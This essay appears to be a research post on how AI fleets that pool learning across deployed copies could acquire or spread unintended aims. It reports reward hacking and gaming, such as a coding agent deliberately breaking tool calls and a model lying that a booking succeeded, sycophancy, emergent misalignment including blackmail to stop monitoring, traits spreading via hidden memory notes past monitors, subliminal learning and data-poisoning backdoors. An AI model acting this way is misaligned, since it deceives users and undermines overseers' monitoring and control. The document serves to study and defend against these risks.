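Many firms have good reasons not to let AI suppliers train on their data. Forethought notes that a promise never to train on customers' data currently wins customers, because a firm's data may be what keeps it ahead of its competitors. Removing names and serial numbers doesn't solve this. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that shares twenty years of equipment-failure records. The supplier's model still learns from them how the manufacturer tells an ordinary fault from the start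 of a serious one.

Forethought expects money to overcome much of this reluctance, since AI trained on a firm's data could create far more value across the economy than the firm could alone. Brown discusses one such deal, Google's proposed purchase of Spirit Airlines' business data, reportedly for $10 million. But Spirit had filed for bankruptcy twice, so it had less to protect than a healthy firm. Forethought also suggests an exclusive arrangement in which the AI learns a firm's work and serves only that firm. This is a fork, and Forethought accepts that it would learn more slowly than with pooled data.

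Lack of trust is another obstacle. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported in July that a researcher had caught the coding tool Grok Build sending entire code repositories to SpaceXAI's cloud storage. The company promised to delete the repositories. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* described growing "paranoia" about customers' intellectual property.

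The pool is smaller than the fleet because some customers refuse to share their sessions. If only 100,000 of a million copies serve customers who share, the chance that the pool receives the one-in-a-million lesson on a given day falls from 63% to about 10%. The missing sessions are also unlikely to be a random sample. For instance, OpenAI doesn't offer its Enterprise customers the option to share inputs and outputs, and their work probably includes many of the harder and more valuable jobs.

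## What would the combined weights aim at?

Faster learning makes a pooled model better at whatever its training rewards, which may not be what its users want. There are three ways the pooled model could end up with an aim that none of the copies had. Merging could produce a compromise between copies that have developed different priorities. Training on a reward collected from the whole fleet could push every copy towards something no user asked for. Or lessons that are harmless separately could change the model's behavior once the developer combines them.

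### Compromise

Forks that serve different customers learn different priorities, and averaging their weights can balance these surprisingly well. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, took a language model with 7 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train two versions of it to summarise news. One reward favoured complete summaries and the other factually accurate ones. The researchers then mixed the weights:

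θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

At λ = 0 the mixture is the first version, and at λ = 1 it is the second. As λ moved from 0 to 1, the model's scores on the two rewards followed nearly the same curve as those of models trained directly on mixtures of the rewards. Mixing the weights takes only two training runs, while direct training takes a new run for every balance a user might want. The method also worked for image captions and for a simulated walker, with one version rewarded for speed alone and the other also for restraint. Like other merges, it depends on a common starting point, because mixing the weights of two models that have stayed close has roughly the same effect as averaging their predictions.

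The merged summariser cares about completeness and accuracy, as its parts did. But a merge can strike a balance that nobody chose. Suppose a single weight θ sets how readily the accounts model asks the bookkeeper before it posts an entry, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). Copy 1 learns from firms that dislike interruptions and copy 2 from firms where a wrong entry is expensive. Their losses are

L₁ = ½ · 1 · (θ − 0)²

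L₂ = ½ · 9 · (θ − 10)²

Separate training takes the copies to 0 and 10, and plain averaging gives θ = 5. The losses there are 12.5 and 112.5, or 125 in total. The total loss is lowest at θ = 9, where its slope, θ + 9(θ − 10), is zero. The losses there are 40.5 and 4.5, or 45 in total.

A single model would also end up at 5 if its developer counted copy 1's loss nine times as heavily as copy 2's, because 9θ + 9(θ − 10) is zero there. So equal averaging amounts to a nine-to-one preference for the firms with less at stake, which neither copy had.

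For losses of this shape, Rame and colleagues prove that each copy's share should be proportional to its importance multiplied by the steepness of its loss. If both copies matter equally, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9, which give the best value, 9. But one share per copy isn't always enough. Suppose there is a second weight with the same preferred values, 0 and 10, but for this weight copy 1's loss is nine times as steep as copy 2's. The best values are then 9 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with a total loss of 90. If the server must use the same shares for both weights, the best it can do is 5 for each, with a total loss of 250.

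Merging also works less well the more the rewards conflict. In the captioning experiments, training for one particular measure of caption quality lowered the scores on the others, and a model trained on that measure and another together did better than the merged model.

Merging models can sometimes lose a trait worth keeping. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models. The merged models' scores on a toxic-text safety test fell towards the base models' level, while their hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Merging a careful fork with a careless one could lose the care in the same way.

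A model with weights halfway between two others doesn't always behave halfway between them, either. Rame and colleagues used a news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires. Neither original model's summary mentioned the mobs arresting anyone, but the equal mixture wrote that they had "arrested and killed" suspects. This is a mistake in one summary and hardly an aim.

### What Composer learned to exploit

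A fleet that trains centrally, as Cursor's does, uses one reward, so a flaw in that reward affects every copy. Jackson and colleagues describe two flaws that Composer learned to exploit.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an invalid call could never earn a bad score. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task.

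A simplified example shows why. If success scores +1, failure −1, and a discarded example 0, a task with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average when Composer tries it, and 0 when it breaks the call. Training makes failed attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, some of the probability those attempts lose goes to the broken call, even if it earns no reward. Breaking the call scores better on average only on hard tasks, where the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

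The other, subtler flaw was that Composer could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward kept favoring more questions without limit, and the rate of editing would have collapsed without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

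Any one of those questions might have been reasonable. The bookkeeper has no reason to complain if the accounts copy asks whether a document is a credit note. The problem became visible only in the editing rate across many sessions, so nobody could have found the fleet's drift by reading one copy's work.

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure) is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any step between the user's screen and the final score. They also think it is harder to get away with, because real users object when their work doesn't get done, whereas in a simulation cheating just raises the score. This second point is reasonable for broken tool calls, but user objections are much less of a safeguard when users like the exploit.

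### What users reward

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

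OpenAI did test the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. The trouble is that the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly placed to catch a model that had become too likeable. (This was an ordinary update and not a continual loop. At Cursor's pace, a fleet would go through about 14 rounds in three days.)

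Meta has measured how much such a reward can change a model's behavior. Users of its chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight by 28%.

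The chatbot also became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When it was trained too strongly to earn hearts, it repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the model had probably learned to imitate those endings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied worse cases in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. Their procedure is close to pooled learning because each round of training uses ratings from conversations with the latest version of the model. The starting model had 8 billion weights and ordinary safety training.

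In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure got bad ratings, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for a harmful plan such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it.

Few real users would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement while treating the other 98% properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it looked no worse than before training. A pool has millions of users, so even a tiny share could supply plenty of feedback of this kind.

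The obvious remedies had limited success. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

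### Habit or aim?

A habit is a response to some cue. If the usual response stops working and the system finds another way to the same outcome, that shows it has an aim.

ChatGPT's goblin metaphors were clearly a habit, because they weren't a means to any further outcome and kept appearing in answers where they weren't rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces them to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

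Composer's broken calls were more selective, since they depended on how likely the task was to fail. Still, a fixed rule such as "if the task looks too hard, break the call" would be enough to produce them. Asking questions looks like another way to avoid a bad score. The two behaviors together don't require an aim, because no copy had to look for either one. Training tried many variations over many sessions and kept the ones that scored well.

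The same goes for the booking assistant. The filter blocked one way of avoiding bad ratings, and the model learned another with further training. In that sense the training loop steered towards approval, but the model in any one conversation may only have been repeating what had worked. GPT-4o's flattery covered many topics, but we can't tell from OpenAI's account whether the model would have changed tactics with users who disliked flattery. The therapy model comes closest to having an aim of its own, because it treated users differently depending on how they would rate it. Even so, a habit triggered by two different cues could produce the same behaviour.

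Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have a better way to tell the two apart, which is to change what the model believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour follows. They train two copies of one model on invented articles. In one set, automated graders reward a compact way of writing loops and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set the preferences are swapped. The measure is

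grader gap = (share of compact loops in the first copy) − (share in the second)

A model that writes loops out of habit will write them the same way in both copies, so its gap will be near zero. A model that follows its grader will have a large positive gap, and one that follows the leadership will have a negative gap.

Across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the gap grew as training went on, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. The gap was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The effect extended beyond coding style, as a late version of o3's willingness to keep a promise to a supervisor depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

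So reinforcement learning can produce something that deserves to be called an aim, which is to do what the grader rewards. A fleet trained on its users' reactions might acquire a similar aim that no contributing copy had before. Until someone runs a test like this on a system such as Composer, it is safer to call its exploits habits.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Combining lessons might also change how a model behaves on subjects that none of the lessons covered. Training on a single narrow subject can already do this. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code, it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. What the training examples imply seems to matter more than the code itself, since most of the effect disappears when the same code is presented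 as material for a security course.

The most systematic measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on thirteen narrow datasets and tested each result for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model behaves badly at rate r before training and r′ after, the shift is

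Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that training used up. For a model that was deceptive in 50% of its answers, a shift of 0.425 would mean a rise to about 71%.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
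| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two newest models had the smallest average shifts, which is encouraging. But the training used adapters, and in Qwen3.8-27B these could reach only part of the network, which may explain its near-zero result. Ministral also became less capable in general, so some of its bad answers may just be mistakes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for response length, the rapid recovery that others had reported largely disappeared.

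Live fleets are unlikely to train on deliberately bad code, but they do learn to exploit their rewards. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a 70-billion-weight model programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as by ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in scenarios unrelated to programming, such as one where they could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models trained with the loopholes closed didn't get worse in those scenarios. Composer's broken calls were a milder case of reward exploitation, and Jackson and colleagues mention no wider change in its conduct.

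Pooling may strengthen such lessons, even though averaging dilutes a discovery made by one copy. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that broad misalignment increased when a fixed amount of bad data was spread over more subjects. The study also found that bad data from four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of internal patterns, a kind of persona that the model had before the training. Blocking these patterns throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

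This could matter for merged forks too. Suppose each of N forks makes a change consisting of a common part s and a part d_k particular to its own job. The average is

s + (1/N) Σ d_k

The common part keeps its full size in the average. If the particular parts are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks by a factor of √N, so merging 100 forks would keep all of the bad persona but only a tenth of what was specific to the jobs. This is a guess about weights based on an experiment with mixed data. In the same study, removing the persona's directions from the weight updates left misalignment at 26.6%, so the trait may not be as easy to separate in the weights as the formula assumes.

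### Harmless parts, harmful whole

The training data in those experiments were bad from the start, but a merge can also go wrong when each part looks harmless. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) describes earlier findings that simply merging a skill such as mathematics or programming into a safety-trained model weakens its safety. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parts did. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), models that were safe individually gave harmful responses at rates of up to 85.4% once merged. Those models had been built to become harmful when merged, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. Still, the result means that a developer can't establish that a merged model is safe by testing only the forks.

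GPT-4o's sycophancy may have been an accident of this sort. OpenAI often tests adjustments to the training process separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Simple addition can produce such a result. Suppose a model resists flattering its users by a margin of 3 points, and each of three changes reduces that margin by 1.2. Any one change leaves a margin of 1.8, and the model passes its tests, but adding all three brings the margin to −0.6, and the model flatters. Averaging the changes instead would reduce the margin by only 1.2, so the model would still pass.

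In most of these cases the model lost a restraint, which is different from gaining an aim. The blackmail scenario fits this description less well, because the model acts to bring something about.

### When the jobs supply the lessons

Developers normally guard against bad generalisation by choosing the training data. They can remove tasks that reward misconduct and add examples of the behaviour they want. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that they lose much of this control when most learning happens while the model is working. The data then comes from customers' jobs, which nobody has selected with the model's values in mind, and training favours whatever behaviour does well at them. The post compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and how salespeople often get better at manipulation.

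The post also points to a small existing case. In *OpenClaw-RL*, a simulated student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written. This was a trivial preference about style, but the student's feedback also trained the agent to help hide where the homework came from.

All this rests on argument rather than experiment, and it applies more strongly to some designs than others. A developer that collects every record centrally can still filter the records, choose the reward and test the result, as Cursor does. It is much less able to do so when forks train inside customers' own systems.

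The post's main reply is character training, which tries to give a model stable values and behavior. The post expresses cautious optimism that this will become good enough to withstand a lot of later training, and suggests that a developer could do a little more of it every day before redeploying the model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) offers some support. It mixed safety examples into narrow training, choosing ones that were much easier for an aligned model to predict than for a misaligned one, or the reverse. This reduced emergent misalignment while still letting the models learn their tasks.

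Jose and Stastny got less encouraging results when they tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, so that cheating would no longer imply bad character. The model then endorsed reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ran from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. So a model can express a belief that doesn't control how it generalises. Training on documents about reward hacking isn't the same as character training, though, and a method that teaches conduct directly may have a deeper effect.

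Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case did work. The model still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. This method would be awkward in a live fleet, because the copies that produce the training data are also doing customers' work. The bookkeeper would be relying on a copy whose instructions permit it to cheat.

### Has pooling produced a new long-term aim?

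None of these experiments has shown what the combined weights would aim at. The model that followed its grader learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning, without pooling from deployed copies. Williams and colleagues imitated a pool, but their conversations lasted only one or two turns. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, where manipulation might be rewarded later, and saw no clear increase in harm. They attributed this to unstable training, so it isn't much evidence that longer tasks are safe.

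A direct test would start with forks trained on different firms' books. Researchers would first check that no fork works towards a longer-term outcome, such as getting firms to rely on the model and stop checking its entries. They would then merge the forks and look for that outcome over months of simulated work. If it appeared, they would block the route the merged model had used, without changing its weights, and see whether the model found another way to reach the same outcome.

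## Can a trait in one copy spread to all of them?

An aim that begins in one copy could also spread to the whole fleet. Running copies share their weights, so a copy that behaves unusually must be reacting to something in its context that the others haven't seen. The trait can reach them only through something they all use, such as shared notes or, under pooling, the common weights.

### Mallen's argument

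Alex Mallen argues that some aims are especially likely to spread this way. His argument, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, goes roughly like this:

1. Among a great many copies, a few adopt an aim that the developer didn't intend and that testing before release didn't reveal.
2. Some of these aims concern the distant future and are easier to achieve with influence over people or other AI systems.
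3. A copy with such an aim has a reason to give it to later copies, which can continue the work after its own job ends.
4. Most other aims provide no such reason. A copy that wants only to balance the importer's books this month gains nothing by changing its successors.
5. If copies can pass anything on, long-term, influence-seeking aims will therefore be more common among later copies than among earlier ones.

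Mallen imagines a model that in some contexts dislikes how its lab treats AI systems. It usually responds in trivial ways, but occasionally it tries to make later copies care more about the issue by leaving a note in a memory bank that people can't read. Over time, the concern might become strong enough for copies to tamper with the training data of future models.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Models do occasionally misbehave in particular contexts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than two responses per million, it was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. A billion responses could include up to 2,000 such cases. But Anthropic found no hidden aim behind them, so they support only part of the first step.

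Some evidence supports the third step. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuade users to invoke them in other chats and to post prompts that recreate them. In the documented cases where models tried to influence other models' training data, they were playing a character that valued its own survival or replication. A model can play such a character without having its aims, though the effect on other models could be similar.

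The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because a trait can spread without any motive. Composer's broken tool calls became common because training rewarded them. In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, one reader argued that traits with quick benefits would outcompete those with delayed benefits. The reader also thought that if training hadn't produced power-seeking aims, deployment probably wouldn't either, and expected sloppy work and cheating to spread first. A reply pointed out that a model may leave training caring only about its score on the current task. The first aim that leads a model to use a new way of influencing later copies might then be a long-term one.

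Mallen calls the risk speculative. In a 2026 Redwood Research follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he calls spread during deployment the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future. He still considers it quite unlikely with current models, which are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

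### Spread through text and through weights

Copies can already influence each other through text. One copy might leave a bad example in shared code, and another might continue the pattern. Mallen also describes a more drastic possibility, in which a copy starts an unauthorised deployment inside the laboratory and uses it to alter other copies' prompts or memory files. He mentions continual weight updates only as a speculative future route.

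A trait is harder to spread through the weights than through text. Suppose a copy concluded that firms should stop checking their books. It could influence other copies through text by writing something persuasive in a file they read. To spread the conclusion through the weights of a fleet that learns from users' reactions, as Composer does, the copy would also have to influence those reactions, because they determine which behaviour training strengthens. Mallen makes this point in a footnote. The copy would already have to be gaming its training, perhaps together with other copies, and even then it might not be able to pass on a specific conclusion. Spreading a trait through the weights is much easier if the developer trains on the text of sessions, because the copy's own words become training material.

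| Route | In use today? | What the trait needs | Copies it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notes and code | Yes | Another copy reads the text and acts on it | Those that read it |
| The public internet | Yes | A copy finds the text through a search or a user's post | Those that find it |
| Training on users' reactions | Yes, at Cursor | Users respond better to work that shows the trait | All |
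| Training on text from sessions | In experiments and ordinary retraining | The text gets through the selection of training data | All |
| Merging forks | In experiments | The trait survives the merge | All |

Training can spread a trait to every copy in one round, but text poses a separate risk because an agent could use it to spread its traits without stealing any weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its character and starts new agents from them.

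### Grok in July 2025

Mallen's real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a short time. He describes this as a trait that spread through the internet during deployment.

xAI's public statements from that month describe two separate problems. The first was an update to code outside the model, which was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Then, when users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral story about "MechaHitler" and gave that name.

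The surname case clearly shows that traits can spread through public text, since the output of some copies changed the behaviour of others with no change to the weights. But nothing in xAI's account suggests that any copy was trying to spread the name. People made the story popular, and copies found it through a search tool. The case doesn't support the claim that long-term aims spread better than other traits.

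### Risk reports

The *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers what would happen if one copy of Mythos came across something that made it misbehave. The copy could try to influence others through code, internal messages or posts that it asked users to make. Anthropic points out that automated monitors or employees watch all of these text channels. Mythos doesn't seem to use coded language in its reasoning, and recent models struggle to write complex ciphers that monitors can't read. So if a large piece of troubling information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably see it. A first attempt might also fail to spread and still expose the problem.

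Anthropic also argues that a misbehaving model would probably not act just once. If it acts on each of n good opportunities with probability p, the chance that it acts exactly once is

np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The chance that the model acts exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it approaches 37% as n grows. Even then, the model is more likely not to act at all, or to act at least twice, and a second attempt gives the monitors another chance. Anthropic makes an exception for an attempt that changes the weights or prompts to discourage later attempts.

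Pooling would undermine much of this reasoning. Anthropic was considering copies that influence each other through text, whereas a pooled update is a set of numbers that no employee can read. Monitors could still examine the sessions that go into the update, but a single change they missed would affect every copy.

Mallen thinks Anthropic's analysis is largely good but complains that the company's overall risk assessment never refers to it. He also expects Mythos's weakness at stealthy planning, which the analysis relies on, to disappear in later models. He found no discussion of spread during deployment in the reports for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

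In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its August 2026 Risk Report. It did so because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of spread between copies. The August report is still indirectly relevant to spread, because Anthropic's argument about Mythos depends on monitoring and, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

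### Subliminal learning

Reading the sessions might not be enough anyway. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Instructions tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
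2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else and keep 10,000 examples.
3. Another copy, the student, trains on these numbers without seeing the teacher's instructions.
4. The researchers put 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", to the student 100 times each.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the researchers replaced those instructions in both training and testing.

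This is close to what could happen in a fleet. The teacher and student had the same weights and differed only in context. Training on the teacher's output moved a trait from the teacher's context into the weights of the student, which had never been given that context.

The standard explanation is easiest to follow when the teacher's weights have changed too. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. On a given input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

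ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even random numbers, either moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move it. The argument doesn't apply if the teacher and student start with different weights.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much it matters that teacher and student start from the same model, using number sequences and mostly small models. When they shared a start, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but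 it made transfer through numbers far stronger. It gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token.

Copies of one deployed model share this starting point, and after a short round the updated model is still similar to the one that produced the data.

The effect can be fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it depended on the size of the adapter and vanished when training changed all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that transfer doesn't require adapters, and Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small model by training all the weights. The effect can also depend on context, since the student that reached 50.4% mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers when the researchers removed its default instructions. This may do little to protect a fleet, because copies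 of one product often run with the same standard instructions.

In these experiments, each student learned from just one teacher. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) used the effect as a pooling method. They trained three forks to prefer cats, pasta and maple trees. Each fork produced 40,000 number sequences, and a new copy of the base model trained on all of them. The forks' preferences had risen by an average of 97.5 percentage points over the base model, and the pooled model's rose by 94.6. Averaging the forks' adapters instead gave a rise of 87.8 points.

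The difference was much larger in a second experiment, with ten forks that had each learned school mathematics. The forks' accuracy was 48.7 percentage points higher than the base model's. Averaging their adapters kept only 0.6 points of this gain, but training on their number sequences kept 22.0. A pool that trains on its copies' output may therefore pick up hidden traits that averaging would mostly lose. But each preference in the first experiment came from a third of the data, and all ten forks in the second had learned the same skill. Neither result shows that a trait in one copy out of thousands would survive, or that findings about a liking for pasta would hold for an aim.

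### Deliberate contamination

People might also plant a trait on purpose. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a developer could stop users from putting a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger, into a model that learns from all of them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a broader worry in a 2025 interview with Patel. If an AI sends out copies to learn and then absorbs their knowledge, it could also take in something like a virus or a hidden goal that could corrupt it.

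Such material can still affect the model when the pool is larger. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested a simple backdoor that made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to create the backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently. The result may not apply to subtler traits, or to training on users' reactions.

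A server that combines separately trained updates can limit each participant's influence. Suppose nine participants change a weight by +0.02 and a tenth, by malice or mistake, changes it by +5. The server could combine the changes in three ways:

- **Plain averaging** gives 0.518, which is almost entirely the tenth participant's doing.
- **Clipping** shrinks any change above a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, the average is 0.028. In general, one participant among N can contribute at most C/N to the average, where C is the limit.
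- **Taking the median** gives 0.02. Extreme values have little effect as long as most participants are honest and want similar changes.

(In practice, servers usually clip the length of a participant's whole update and take the median separately for each weight.)

The median completely removes a lesson that only one participant has learned, whereas plain averaging only weakens it. A bakery with unusual records could lose its lessons for the same reason. Clipping still allows slow change, because a participant that pushes the same way for r rounds can contribute up to rC/N.

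A developer that trains centrally, like Cursor, has no separate updates to clip. It could instead cap how much of the training data comes from any one customer. Composer's users mainly supply reactions to text that the model wrote, which gives them less control than if the model were trained to imitate their own words.

### Would a rare trait die out?

Whether a trait spreads through shared text depends on R, the average number of similar notes that each note carrying the trait leads copies to write in the next round. If old notes expire, one note becomes R^r notes after r rounds. At R = 1.1, one note becomes about 1,000 after 73 rounds, while at R = 0.9, 1,000 notes fall to one after about 66. Deleting notes often and filtering new ones lowers R. Mallen in effect argues that a long-term aim raises R, because copies with the aim try to pass it on.

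Training on users' reactions is much less favourable to a rare trait. Take a simple case where a single weight controls how often the trait appears. If it appears in a small share p of jobs and earns A more reward than the usual behaviour, one training step raises p by about

ηAp²

One factor of p arises because training can reinforce the trait only when it occurs, and the other because a given change in the weight moves a small probability less than a moderate one. With ηA = 0.1, a trait that appears in 1% of jobs takes about 500 steps to double in frequency, and one that appears in one job in a million takes about five million. If users never notice the trait, A is zero and the trait doesn't grow on average. Real models have no separate weight for each trait, so a rare trait could grow faster if it shares weights with something users reward.

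Merging forks would dilute such a trait too, unless many of them had it. Filtering helps mainly with traits that show in the text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues that stops a model from expressing a hidden trait when only a minority of its datasets carry it. The method doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one of those datasets.

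So a strange aim in a single copy would probably die out in a pool that learns from reactions, unless it made the copy's work more popular. But many copies might develop the same aim. Mallen suggests that unusually ambitious tasks could bring out such aims, and a large fleet might take on thousands of similar tasks in the same week. If those tasks all had the same effect, the trait would not be rare when the round began, and dilution would offer much less protection.

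## Does pooling favour aims that outlast a single task?

Pooling does not by itself favour aims that outlast a single task. Mallen's argument starts with a copy that already has such an aim, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no direct reason to acquire one, because it rewards what the model does within an episode, the stretch of activity over which the trainer counts the score. Keeping the weights from round to round doesn't change that. But a developer could unintentionally reward longer aims by how it chooses between versions of the model or how long it waits before scoring their work. A model might also arrive at a longer aim by reasoning about its own values.

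### What the update leaves out

Write τ for everything that happens in one episode and R(τ) for its reward. For the accounts copy, τ might be one month's books, with all the documents, entries and corrections, and R the share of entries that the bookkeeper accepts. For a whole episode, the policy gradient that Cursor uses becomes

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

where π(τ) is the probability that the model takes the actions in τ, given the situations it meets. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this by splitting the probability of an episode into the chance of its starting situation, the chance of each action and the chance of each response from the world. Only the actions depend on the weights, so the rest drops out of the slope. That is exactly right when prompts come from a fixed dataset. In a live fleet it is an approximation, because last month's copies have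 changed what this month's bookkeepers send and how closely they check it.

The product rule shows what goes missing. Let d(s) be the share of jobs that start in situation s, and V(s) the average reward the model earns from there. J is the sum of d(s)V(s), so if the model's behaviour also affects d, the full slope is

∇J = Σ d(s) ∇V(s) + Σ V(s) ∇d(s)

The first sum rewards doing better in whatever situations arise. The second sum, which ordinary training leaves out, rewards bringing about situations in which it is easy to score well.

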